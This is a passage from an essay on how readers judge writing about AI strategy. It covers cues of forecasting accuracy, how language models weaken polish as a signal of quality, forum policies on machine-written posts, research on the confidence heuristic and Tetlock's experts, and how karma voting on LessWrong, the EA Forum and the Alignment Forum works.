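In the 2019 tournament, with 485 forecasters, accuracy correlated at 0.20 with dialectical complexity and 0.18 with comparison classes, but only 0.11 with elaborative complexity. In earlier tournaments, held from 2010 to 2015, the correlations were 0.28 for dialectical complexity and 0.32 for comparison classes. Longer explanations score higher on all these measures, so length might have explained the results, but in both datasets comparison classes and dialectical complexity predicted accuracy significantly better than word count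 did.

In one year of the earlier tournaments, forecasters also ticked a box to say whether they had used a comparison class. Their answers correlated with accuracy at 0.15, while the software's analysis of their writing correlated at 0.33, so the writing was better evidence of a good method than the forecasters' own claims.

Hedging was a less reliable sign. Words like "maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with accuracy in the 2019 data (0.17) but not in the earlier data (0.03). Zong and colleagues also compared each analyst's more accurate forecasts of company earnings with the same analyst's less accurate ones. The more accurate forecasts contained fewer uncertain statements. The researchers suggest that skilled forecasters hedge more in general, but that any one person is more often right when they feel sure. Analysts who hedged more did tend to make smaller errors on average, but the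 study covered only 19 analysts.

A correlation of 0.32 means that comparison classes account for about 10 percent of the differences in accuracy between forecasters, and 0.18 means about 3 percent. Text can still be useful before any outcomes are known. Zong and colleagues found that a forecaster's first written explanation was about as informative as the accuracy of their first forecast. Of the 100 forecasters their models ranked highest from that explanation alone, between 64 and 67 were in the better half, compared with 62 when they ranked people by the accuracy of their first forecast and 50 by chance.

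This link is probably weaker in AI strategy than in these tournaments. Karvetski and colleagues point out that tournaments reward only accuracy, while elsewhere people make vague forecasts and mix analysis with advocacy. They recommend testing the same features in debates such as the one between hawks and doves on national security, which is much more like the AI debate than a tournament is. Writers who want to persuade can add a few "howevers" without weighing any counterarguments. The data also date from 2019 or earlier, when forecasters had to write careful-looking paragraphs themselves instead of having a language model do it.

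### Why a cheap signal stops working

Polished prose used to take time, and it was easier to write for someone who understood the subject and cared about the work, so it gave even readers who couldn't check the content weak evidence of quality. Anyone can now produce it in seconds with a language model. A commenter on LessWrong called writing something yourself a "proof-of-work", which using a language model greatly reduces or even destroys.

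A hypothetical example shows how much less informative polish could become with language models. Suppose half of all papers are sound, and that 60 percent of sound papers and 30 percent of weak ones are well polished. A polished paper then has a 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or 67 percent, chance of being sound. If language models raise the polished share to 95 percent of sound papers and 90 percent of weak ones, that chance falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51 percent, barely above the 50 percent chance for any paper.

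In the lens model's terms, the validity of polish as a cue has collapsed. Readers may still rely on polish as much as before, because they learned to trust it before language models and nothing forces them to stop. The readers most at risk of being misled are therefore those who once had good reason to trust it.

The change has some benefit, because polish was also a sign that the author had grown up speaking English or could pay an editor, and neither makes research better. Most of the students in the New Zealand experiment were writing in a second language. If a chatbot improves their writing as the editors did, readers will stop marking their work down for a reason unrelated to its content.

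### Two million preprints

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this change in 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The preprints dated from January 2018 to June 2024 and came from three large archives covering mathematics, physics and computing, biology, and the social sciences and humanities.

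To detect machine help, they took abstracts from before 2023, when ChatGPT was not yet in wide use, treated them as human writing, and had a GPT-3.5 model rewrite them. They compared how often each word appeared in the two versions to find which words the model favoured, then flagged later abstracts whose mix of words looked more like the rewritten set. This statistical method covers only abstracts, can't identify which co-author used the model, and almost certainly misses people who edited the output heavily.

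Authors posted more papers after their first flagged manuscript, an increase of 36 to 60 percent relative to similar authors, depending on the archive. The increase was generally larger for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions than for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, which fits the idea that the models make it easier to write in a second language.

Kusumegi and colleagues studied the link between language and quality in preprints posted since 2023. They measured the complexity of the prose, not its clarity, by reversing the sign of the Flesch readability score, so that long sentences and long words counted as complex. Their proxy for quality was whether the paper had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

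Among papers that showed no signs of language model use, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published. Abstracts that did show signs of it were more complex on average, but among those papers greater complexity went with a lower chance of publication. This pattern appeared in all three archives and held when the researchers controlled for field and month of posting. It also held when they measured syllables per word, the share of clauses built on present participles, or the amount of promotional language.

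The result for human-written papers is compatible with the New Zealand experiment. Feld and colleagues found that the easier of two versions of the same paper did better, while Kusumegi and colleagues compared different papers and found that those with harder abstracts did better. Both can be true if ambitious technical work needs longer words and every paper gains from good editing.

If complex prose had only become easier to produce, its link with quality should have faded towards zero. The link turned negative instead, so complex machine-assisted papers must be worse in some way. Perhaps complexity now indicates how much of the text the model wrote, and authors who relied on the model most had the least to say. Kusumegi and colleagues lean towards this explanation and conclude that complex machine-written language often disguises weak science.

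Alternatively, reviewers in 2023 and 2024 may have learned to recognise a chatbot's style and marked papers down for it, even if the papers were no worse.

The choice between these explanations depends on how well publication measures quality, and the measure has several weaknesses. A preprint posted in January 2023 had almost 18 months to reach a journal, while one posted in May 2024 had a few weeks. Comparing papers from the same month helps, but some fields take years to publish anything, and many researchers never submit a preprint at all. More seriously, the New Zealand experiment suggests that reviewers' verdicts change with the writing even when the research stays the same, so the link between prose and publication partly reflects reviewers' taste. In the lens model's terms, publication is itself a judgment based on cues, so it can't serve as a clean criterion.

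Kusumegi and colleagues checked their result against reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference in 2024, and the reversal appeared again. Using these scores avoids the problems of timing and of papers that nobody submitted. But the reviewers had read the same prose, so their scores could reflect a reaction against chatbot style. Checking whether the flagged papers' results replicate less often would be a better test.

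The study also ends in June 2024. Its authors say that later models might amplify, change or even reverse what they found, and the models of 2026 write far better than GPT-3.5. Nobody has repeated the analysis on forum posts about AI strategy, which no journal accepts or rejects. The argument that language models make fluent prose easier to produce still applies to these posts, since a model can turn a list of bullet points into an essay as easily as it can rewrite an abstract.

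### What the forums decided to do

LessWrong published its first policy on machine-written text in 2025. First-time writers could not use any AI text. Established users could use AI as an assistant if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result and left out anything they hadn't verified. As a rough guide, the moderators asked for at least one minute of work per 50 words, or an hour for a 3,000-word post. This restores some of the effort that using a model removes. The moderators also asked people to avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant.

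In early 2026 LessWrong replaced most of this. The moderators admitted that the rule about style had amounted to a ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else. Under the new rules, users must put machine-written text in a visibly separate block that names the model. This includes text that a model wrote and a person revised, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially edited. It doesn't include light editing, code, or facts and arguments that a person found with a model's help. Software automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold for unmarked machine writing. It now screens established users' posts too, and the moderators have lowered the threshold.

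The moderators' main reason, which has little to do with quality, is that they regard a post as testimony about what its author believes. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a claim, it doesn't help to learn that the author didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, isn't that confident. The moderators warn that even when a model only edits a post, it often adds qualifiers and swaps words in ways that change the meaning, and that authors tend not to notice. This matters to readers who treat hedges as a clue to accuracy, because a hedge inserted by a model isn't evidence of the author's doubts.

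Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments. He often dictates a draft, has a model turn it into prose and edits the result. He feared having to mark several popular posts as machine-written, and expected readers to take the mark as a sign of "slop". The moderators replied that his posts were fine because the changes were light and their detector gave the posts a score of zero. Nanda proposed that authors declare that they stood behind every word. One moderator didn't trust people to judge that correctly, and said that even some high-karma users got it wrong.

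The EA Forum adopted its own policy in May 2026, which required authors to disclose machine-written text at the top of a post. This worked badly because people who had used AI only for research added needless disclosures, while some people who posted low-effort generated text claimed to have edited it substantially. In July the EA Forum (2026) switched to scanning every post with Pangram, a commercial detector, and labelling posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written where appropriate. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little machine writing get no label, and authors can dispute the result. Comments and short posts are not labelled.

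The EA Forum's moderators considered relying on upvotes and downvotes to deal with machine-written posts, but decided against it. They had seen many posts that looked good but, on closer reading, contained no ideas, or only a couple of bullet points' worth surrounded by padding. Readers have to spend time on such a post to find this out, and machine writing is getting harder to recognise. The moderators also rejected a ban, because some writers find language models helpful and some readers don't mind. Instead they label posts, move low-quality ones off the front page and let readers choose.

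The case for labels is stronger if Kusumegi and colleagues are right that complex language means different things in human and machine-assisted text, because readers could then weigh the prose differently in each. In the earlier example, a polished post labelled as human-written would again have a 67 percent chance of being sound. Labels help only while the detector is accurate. The EA Forum's moderators call Pangram "remarkably accurate" but give no error rates, and a commenter on LessWrong's first policy warned in 2025 that new submissions were getting harder to distinguish from human writing.

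Users of the EA Forum disagreed about what the label is for. One wanted it because he values talking to a person, and he trusted votes to deal with bad research ("Karma will sort that out"). Another pointed out that an author can adopt a chatbot's mistaken findings and write them up in their own words. That post would get no label, while a carefully checked argument that a model had helped to phrase might get one.

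## The confidence heuristic and when it misleads

Readers also judge an essay by how sure its author sounds. The confidence heuristic is the habit of inferring knowledge or accuracy from expressed confidence. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it on college students, who compared two fictional financial advisers that gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. They also thought this adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had been right more often. A press release from Wake Forest University, where Stone taught, reports that two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser.

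Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of claims that prove right. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the events they call 80 percent likely will happen. If only 60 percent happen, the forecaster is overconfident. Checking this takes many forecasts, because one failed 90 percent forecast could be bad luck. Calibration is only part of forecasting skill. Where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

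### Four ways to sound sure

An essay can be confident in at least four ways. Its wording can be assertive, it can state a high probability, it can give a precise number (a single year for the arrival of AGI, say, instead of a range), and it can leave out caveats. These features often appear together, but they don't have to. Here are two invented sentences about AI risk:

- "Advanced AI is going to do grave damage to society."
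- "I could easily be wrong, but I'd say there's a 90 percent chance that by the end of 2030 an AI system will have shut down part of a country's power grid without anyone telling it to."

| | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive wording | Yes | No |
| High stated probability | None stated | 90 percent |
| Precise number | No | Yes, with a date |
| Absence of caveats | Yes | No |

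The first sentence sounds surer but commits its author to very little. It has no date, and people can always argue about what counts as grave damage, so nobody can score it. The second sounds more modest, but its author risks a bad score. On the Brier score, where lower is better, its 90 percent forecast earns 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50 percent forecast earns 0.25 either way. The opening caveat doesn't change the score, and it fits badly with the forecast, since someone who could easily be wrong should probably not say 90 percent.

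Low probabilities can mislead in a similar way. A writer who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 2 percent may sound doubtful but is 98 percent sure it won't happen.

Psychologists find that different kinds of confidence don't always go together, in people's beliefs as well as in their wording. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, distinguished three kinds of overconfidence, which are overrating one's own performance, overrating it relative to other people's, and being too sure that one knows the truth. The third kind, precision, increased with age, but there was little evidence that the other two did.

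Most experiments on the confidence heuristic vary only one of the four features, usually the stated probability, so their results apply more directly to essays that give probabilities than to essays that are merely forceful.

### When confidence comes from knowledge

The confidence heuristic can be a sensible rule. In 1995, the economists Thomas and McFadyen described it in a mathematical model that assumes people express more confidence when they have better information and listeners find confident people more persuasive. If both assumptions hold and everyone wants the same outcome, the group tends to follow whoever knows most, even when that person can't explain what they know. The model doesn't cover a used-car dealer who promises that a car will last five more years, because the dealer and the buyer want different things.

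*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) tested both halves of the model in three experiments with real money. In the first, pairs of students looked at the same nine photographs of faces. Each student also had a police-style composite picture of a suspect, which the other couldn't see. One composite closely resembled one of the photographs, and the other resembled none of them strongly. The pair talked for up to two minutes, and then each student chose a face. Each earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if they agreed on a wrong one, and nothing if they disagreed.

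The second experiment replaced the faces with simple shapes. Students judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target, and one partner's target made the answer much easier to see. In the third experiment, some pairs did this task face to face and others used an instant-messaging program from separate rooms.

| Experiment | Participants | Confidence with strong / weak evidence (0 to 100) | Trials on which the partner with strong evidence prevailed | Trials on which the partner with weak evidence prevailed |
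|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 56 | 70 / 57 | 61% | 32% |
| Shapes | 82 | 84 / 68 | 86% | 8% |
| Shapes, in person or by text | 78 | 82 / 71 | 85% | 10% |

People with better evidence were more confident and usually won their partners over. In a pilot study, people with the weak composites picked the target face 7 percent of the time if they worked alone and 60 percent of the time if they first talked to a better-informed partner. Pulford and colleagues had expected face-to-face conversation to work better, because it carries tone of voice and facial expression, but the text-only pairs did about as well. That result is relevant to forums, where readers have only the text.

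The experiments varied the evidence and let confidence follow from it, so they can't show how much of the persuasion came from confidence alone. In the first experiment, partners could also give reasons, such as the length of the suspect's ears. Reasons probably mattered less in the third, where in many conversations one person named a shape and the other did little more than agree. Persuasion there seemed to depend on who proposed an answer first. The partner with strong evidence proposed first on 73 percent of trials, and people who proposed first more often were also more persuasive (the correlation was about 0.4), even when their evidence was weak. Dominant people and people less open to new ideas were also more persuasive when they had weak evidence.

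AI strategy differs from these tasks in two ways. First, both partners in the tasks earned most by finding the right answer, so neither had a reason to bluff. Someone who posts an essay on AI strategy may sincerely want AI to go well, but may also want readers' agreement, a reputation or a grant. Pulford and colleagues leave open whether the heuristic works when motives are mixed like this. Second, the tasks were designed so that confidence was strongly linked to knowledge. In contrast, *Trust is a two-way street* (Haran and Weisel, 2025) describes the relation between confidence and accuracy as weak to nonexistent, and cites studies in which people still followed confident advisers who had inflated their confidence to gain influence.

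### What happens when readers can check

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) reports studies in which advisers' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. In the first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. They spread their confidence over 14 ten-pound bands, then saw an adviser's answer and could revise their own. The researchers told participants the advisers had seen full-body photographs. More accurate guesses earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

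Each participant got advice on the weights of people in photographs from one of four fictional advisers. Two advisers were very sure of their answers (95 percent on average) and two were unsure (30 percent). Within each pair, one adviser was right about the first five photographs and the other was off by 20 to 40 pounds on all five. Participants saw the person's true weight after each of these photographs. For the next five, the advice was correct but came with no stated confidence, and participants got no feedback. They then rated their adviser's credibility.

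The second study, with 377 people, used only the five photographs on which advisers stated their confidence. After each photograph, one group learned for free how accurate the adviser had been. Another group was not told. A third could buy the information for one lottery ticket per photograph. The most anyone could earn on a photograph was two tickets.

The participants who got free feedback judged their advisers well. The table shows average credibility ratings, with higher numbers meaning more credible.

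| Adviser | First study | Second study, free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right and sure | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Right and unsure | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Wrong and unsure | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Wrong and sure | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Confidence helped advisers who were right, though the gain in the second study was small enough to be due to chance. It clearly hurt those who were wrong. This supports the calibration hypothesis, which holds that people reward confidence only when it proves justified.

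In the first study, sounding sure raised an adviser's credibility rating by 0.33 points if the adviser was right and lowered it by 0.61 if wrong. An adviser who cared only about credibility should therefore sound sure only if the chance of being right was above 0.61 / (0.33 + 0.61), or about 65 percent. In the second study the threshold was about 81 percent. These figures are rough because each adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, but they show how feedback can give even a selfish adviser a reason to be honest.

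In the second study by Sah and colleagues, participants who got no feedback on accuracy rated confident advisers 3.54 for credibility and unsure ones 3.20, whether or not the advice was accurate. Sah and colleagues also measured persuasion as the distance a participant's estimate moved, divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. A score of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

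| Feedback on accuracy | Persuasion by sure advisers | Persuasion by unsure advisers | Could the difference easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free (first study) | 0.67 | 0.71 | Yes (p = 0.40) |
| Free (second study) | 0.72 | 0.63 | Yes (p = 0.20) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | No (p = 0.003) |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | No (p = 0.01) |

People who could buy feedback did so 22 percent of the time, and 56 percent never did. Only 35 percent of those whose adviser sounded sure checked by buying feedback at least once, compared with 53 percent of those whose adviser sounded unsure. Among people who never bought feedback, advisers who sounded sure scored 0.83 for persuasion and those who sounded unsure scored 0.42. Among buyers the scores were almost equal (0.67 and 0.68), but people who chose to buy feedback may have been more careful to begin with.

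If advisers generally mean what they say, someone who knows nothing else about two of them should give more weight to the one who says 95 percent. Failing to check the advice is harder to defend. Feedback was expensive, so buying little of it may have been reasonable, but a confident adviser's mistakes do more damage because people move further towards the advice.

Outcomes in AI strategy arrive late or never, so readers are mostly in the position of the group that got no feedback. When a forecast has come due, they are more like the group that had to pay for feedback, because comparing an old post with what happened takes an afternoon that most readers would rather spend on something new. If readers behave like these participants, they will check the most confident authors least. The experiments used students, photographs and advisers who were wrong five times in a row, so the size of the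 effect could be quite different for essays.

### Why a good record can flatter an overconfident adviser

Price and Stone's students did see how the stocks performed, and most still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest several reasons. The students apparently had no money at stake, and the two advisers' stated probabilities differed by only 15 percentage points. The advisers also always agreed on whether a stock would rise or fall, and both were right on 18 of the 24 stocks.

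A simplified version shows why such a record can mislead. Suppose the moderate adviser says 75 percent every time and the extreme one says 90 percent, and both are right three times out of four. The extreme adviser is closer to the truth each time they are right, but scores much worse on the other six stocks. The average Brier score is 0.19 for the moderate adviser and 0.21 for the extreme one, so the moderate adviser is better overall. A student who asked after each stock which adviser had done better would still have picked the extreme one.

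People seem to find it hard to correct for an adviser's overconfidence or underconfidence, even with a lot of feedback. *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022) gives the example of two classmates, Anna and Emma, who both scored 70 percent on their last maths test. Anna had been certain that she got everything right, while Emma had expected 60 percent. Now Anna is 90 percent sure that she can solve an equation, and Emma is 70 percent sure. After correcting for their records, Anna's chance of solving it is nearer 60 percent and Emma's is nearer 80, so Emma is the better person to ask.

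Stanciu and Fiser had 60 people watch two fictional advisers make 120 choices each, with the right answers shown. The participants then placed 60 bets using only the advisers' conflicting advice. Their bets didn't match those of someone who corrected each adviser's stated confidence for calibration. Calibration still had some effect, since confident advisers had more influence only when they were also well calibrated. Readers may therefore learn that a particular writer exaggerates without working out by how much.

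### Do people dislike uncertain advice?

Writers who believe that doubt puts readers off have a reason to hide their own. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 preregistered studies that tested this belief with 17,615 participants, most of whom forecast the results of sports matches. Participants made their own prediction and then saw one from a statistical model or, in two studies, a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, such as a total of 45 points in an American football game. Others also saw a range, such as a 75 percent chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose which of the two predictions to submit for a cash bonus.

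In 11 of Gaertig and Simmons's 12 studies, people followed advice more often when it came with a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The results held for good and bad advice, for wider and narrower ranges, and whether or not participants knew the adviser's record. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an adviser who claims to know exactly what will happen may not seem believable. A range also lets people see whether their own guess is plausible.

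This is consistent with Sah and colleagues' findings, because the two teams studied different kinds of confidence. An adviser who is 30 percent sure of a ten-pound band admits they are probably wrong, while one who gives a best guess and a 75 percent range admits that the future is uncertain but shows that they know roughly how uncertain it is. A writer on AI timelines who says "2031, and probably between 2028 and 2040" is like the second adviser, so on this evidence the range is unlikely to reduce the writer's influence.

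How readers judge confidence may also depend on how reflective they are. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) measured reflectiveness with a short test of puzzles with obvious but wrong answers. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and rated moderately confident advisers as more expert, unless the situation made high certainty seem reasonable. The pattern appeared in financial advice, product performance and sports.

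An earlier finding from Price and Stone complicates this. Their third experiment suggested that people who enjoy thinking hard (those with a greater "need for cognition") were more likely to prefer the overconfident adviser. Both findings could be true, since enjoying thought and catching a tempting mistake are different traits, but together they make it risky to assume that thoughtful people recognize overconfidence.

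### Humility as a stand-in

Writers on LessWrong often begin a post with an "epistemic status", where they state how sure they are and why. Readers there tend to admire careful hedging. If they resemble Palmeira and Heath's reflective participants, they will find an author writing about AI more credible when the author sounds moderately sure than when the author sounds certain. None of these experiments recruited forum readers, so the comparison is a guess.

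Such a preference protects readers from one kind of bluff but can encourage feigned doubt. Anyone can add "I could be wrong about all this" to an essay in a few seconds, and language models add qualifiers without being asked. If readers reward the phrase, authors will use it whether or not they have any doubts, and it will become a less reliable cue, as polish did once language models made it easy to produce. Visible humility then becomes another stand-in for correct analysis. For example, a reader who likes the modest opening of the second invented sentence about AI risk may give the author credit for caution while accepting a forecast of 90 percent.

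Hedging words were an unreliable guide even in the forecasting tournaments that Karvetski and colleagues studied, where nobody had much reason to fake them. Readers might therefore do better to judge caveats by their content than to count them. A general admission of fallibility fits any essay, so it is less informative than a specific caveat. For example, someone who argues that Anthropic's lead makes AI safer could write, "This fails if rivals would have adopted safety policies anyway." The author has to know where the argument is weak to write that, and readers can look for evidence on the point.

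Palmeira and Heath found another cue that may be more useful than a modest tone. When advisers made several predictions, people thought them more expert if their confidence varied from one to the next, even when their average confidence was lower. This makes some sense, because a writer who is 95 percent sure of one claim and 55 percent sure of another tells readers which to rely on, while a writer who hedges everything equally doesn't. But varied confidence is also easy to fake, and only outcomes can show whether the claims given high probabilities were the ones that came true.

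### Tetlock on fame and accuracy

The best-known evidence on confident public experts comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, Tetlock spent almost 20 years asking experts to rate, from 0 to 10, the likelihood of three possible outcomes of a political or economic event, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. According to a review on Iowa City Public Library's *Superforecasting* page, 284 experts made 82,361 predictions. About 15 percent of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27 percent of their "sure things" did not.

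Popular accounts often say that the famous experts were the least accurate. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes the critic Louis Menand, who wrote that more self-confident and famous experts are less accurate. A Marquette University Law School page calls fame the only consistent predictor of accuracy, with famous experts doing worse.

The book itself makes a narrower claim on page 63, in a passage Stafforini reproduces. Experts who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (r = 0.37) and less in the limelight (r = 0.28). These correlations are modest, since balanced thinking accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in overconfidence and 8 percent in prominence. They also don't directly measure the link between fame and overconfidence. If balanced thinking were the only thing connecting the two, their correlation would be about 0.10 (0.37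 × 0.28).

Tetlock does connect them directly elsewhere in the book. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes him as writing that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than colleagues who worked far from the limelight. But an overconfident expert can still be more accurate than a well-calibrated one. Suppose one expert picks the right side of yes-or-no questions 80 percent of the time but always claims to be 95 percent sure, while another says 50 percent every time and is perfectly calibrated. The first has the better Brier score, 0.18 against 0.25.

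Tetlock came closer to the popular version in an article for Project Syndicate, reprinted as *The problem with punditry*. He mentions the sceptics' warning that fame could go with lower accuracy in the long run, and says his results suggest the sceptics are closer to the truth. His first evidence is again about overclaiming, which he found most reliably among pundits who predicted booms or doom. The safest reading is that prominent experts exaggerated how much they knew. The correlations on page 63 are not enough to show that they were also the worst forecasters.

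The finding also doesn't show whether fame makes experts overconfident or overconfidence makes them famous. Tetlock writes on the same page that causality surely runs in both directions, since overconfident experts may be more quotable and may also seek more attention. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that an expert who wants media attention should be strident and claim to know more than they do. *Ditch the 'Experts'* (Colvin, 2006) quotes his suggestion that authoritative-sounding experts, ratings-seeking media and an attentive public may be "locked in a symbiotic triangle".

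Tetlock calls experts who explain everything with one big idea hedgehogs, and those who draw on many ideas foxes. On WNYC Studios' radio programme *The Guessing Game*, he said that hedgehogs would be overrepresented among the experts who had made the most spectacularly far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years, but that foxes had clearly better averages. A writer famous for one startling, correct prediction about AI could therefore be a poor guide to the next one, and readers would need to check the writer's other forecasts to find out.

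## How votes are cast and counted on the three forums

Anyone who opens a post on LessWrong, the EA Forum or the Alignment Forum can see at once how earlier readers voted on it, while checking the writer's old forecasts takes an afternoon. Each post and comment has a karma score, which is the points voters have added minus the points they have removed. Authors also have a karma total, the sum of the scores on what they have written, and it determines how much their own votes count.

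### Ordinary and strong votes

A reader who clicks the arrow beside a post casts an ordinary vote. Holding the button down, or tapping it twice on a phone, casts a strong vote, which is worth more points. Both can go up or down. Vote weight, the number of points one vote adds or removes, rises with the voter's karma. LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, last edited in April 2024, lists the values, and the EA Forum's *Vote strength* gives the same ones. These are some of the steps:

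| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

LessWrong capped ordinary votes at 2 points in February 2020, though some users still describe ordinary votes worth 3. The developers who drew up the original scale in 2018 wrote that they "just picked some numbers that felt right". The scale is roughly logarithmic, so a user's first 1,000 points of karma raise their strong vote from 1 to 6, and the next 9,000 raise it only to 9. The widest gap in voting power is therefore between newcomers and regulars.

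Suppose ten newcomers with 5 karma each upvote an essay on AI strategy, and so do two long-standing users with 25,000 karma each.

| Voters | Kind of vote | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten newcomers | Ordinary or strong | 10 |
| Two long-standing users | Ordinary | 4 |
| Two long-standing users | Strong | 20 |

If the two long-standing users cast strong upvotes, the essay reaches 30 points, two thirds of them from those two voters. If they cast strong downvotes, it falls to −10, even though the other ten voters upvoted it. Ordinary downvotes would leave it at 6. The score therefore depends on how many people voted each way, who they were, and which of them cast strong votes.

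Nothing limits how often a person may vote strongly. The developers hoped that good faith and the small inconvenience of holding down the button would keep people from overusing strong votes. One user objected that a vague, unenforced limit rewards whoever ignores it. Votes are anonymous, so other readers can't tell how often someone votes strongly.

*Eliminate or Adjust Strong Upvotes to Improve the Forum*, an EA Forum post, criticizes the site for automatically casting each author's strong vote for their own post, which gave one co-authored post a starting score of 8 or 9 points. Under the current table, a post by someone with 25,000 karma would start at 10 and a newcomer's at 1.

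### From score to front page

*Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* explains that LessWrong has long sorted its front page with a formula borrowed from Hacker News, a technology news site:

ranking score = karma / (age + b)^a

The constants a and b control how quickly a post sinks. For example, if b is 2 hours and a is 1.5, a day-old post with 100 points gets a score of 100 / 26^1.5, or about 0.75. A two-hour-old post with 10 points gets 10 / 4^1.5, or 1.25, so it appears higher. If two posts are the same age, the one with twice the karma gets twice the ranking score. A few heavy votes in the first hours can therefore keep a post in view while other readers arrive, some of whom will vote for it too.

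A post's position depends on its topic as well as its karma. LessWrong lets users raise or lower the karma used to sort posts on chosen topics, and by default it boosts posts on rationality and on understanding the world. The team introduced this default when posts about AI seemed likely to crowd out everything else. In June 2022, the EA Forum began cutting the karma of posts about the effective altruism movement by 25 or 50 percent in its ranking, depending on the reader's account, and it later moved them into a section that starts out collapsed. Its staff thought these posts collected artificially high karma because anybody could have an opinion on them. If that is right, scores on different subjects are not comparable, and an essay about which AI company to work for may have an advantage over one about the economics of computer chips.

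Moderators also make choices that don't depend on votes. By default, LessWrong's front page shows only posts that moderators judge to be of lasting interest and written to explain rather than persuade. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude many essays on AI strategy, which often argue for a course of action. The moderators pick about three posts a week to feature and email to subscribers, who numbered more than 30,000 in January 2025.

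For logged-in users, about half the posts on LessWrong's front page now come from the formula and half from a recommendation system. In *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*, a developer reports that people shown early versions of the system clicked 20 to 30 percent more often than a control group. On closer inspection, this was because the system was showing them the most clickbait-like posts. The team then changed the recommended posts more often and required that half of them be over a year old and only a fifth be less than 30 days old. Clicks fell, but the developer thought the recommendations were better.

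Votes did not help fix this. The system already took them as an input, but readers seldom voted, and when they did, they seemed to vote for clickbait at least as readily as for other posts. This is one developer's impression, without published figures, but the developer had the site's data and no obvious reason to criticize its voting system.

### The Alignment Forum's second score

The Alignment Forum shares its software and database with LessWrong, and its discussions range from technical models of AI to strategy. On LessWrong, each Alignment Forum post has two scores: ordinary karma, which any LessWrong user can affect by voting, and a score marked with the Greek letter omega, which only people entitled to vote on the Alignment Forum can affect. When one of these people votes on the post on LessWrong, both scores change.

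Membership of the Alignment Forum is hard to get. The forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, part of a guide it updated in 2021, puts the number of members at 50 to 100. Members can post directly and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify, and an offer usually comes only after several members are excited by a person's work. Everyone else can write on LessWrong and hope for promotion, or submit a post to the Alignment Forum and wait a few days for a decision. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, an administrator says that he decides whom to invite by reading a person's comments and asking, "would I reliably promote content like this?"

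The omega score is thus closer to a vote among specialists. The guide describes the forum's system of members rating quality as a kind of peer review, and expresses the hope that it will serve a young field better than journals would. But members can vote after reading only the title, whereas a journal's referees have to read the paper and give reasons. A specialist's vote is also more informative on some questions than on others. Years of alignment research should help someone find a flaw in a training method, but it is less clear that they help someone judge how rival companies or governments will behave.

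### Worth reading, or true?

LessWrong asks people to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. The EA Forum is more specific, and suggests a strong upvote for a post that taught the voter something important or that many more people would benefit from seeing, and a downvote for one that contains a relevant error. It asks people not to cast strong votes just because they agree or disagree. A high score on either site therefore does not officially mean that a post is correct, since a voter may think an essay is wrong about Anthropic and still want more essays like it.

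How people actually vote is less clear. One EA Forum user wrote that they upvote well-made points they agree with, and sometimes vote strongly to support a person or an opinion "strategically". Another said they add something for "well-written-ness" and for the cleverness of the idea. These are two people's accounts of their own habits, but the second habit would let good prose raise a score directly.

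Vote totals also depend on readership. During the 2018 debate over strong votes, a LessWrong developer pointed out that if everyone voted on a comment according to how good they thought it was, its total would depend more on how many people saw it than on its quality. Some users correct for this by not upvoting anything whose total already seems high enough. The developer suggested showing something closer to an average, and hiding it until the reader had voted, but thought this would be a big change.

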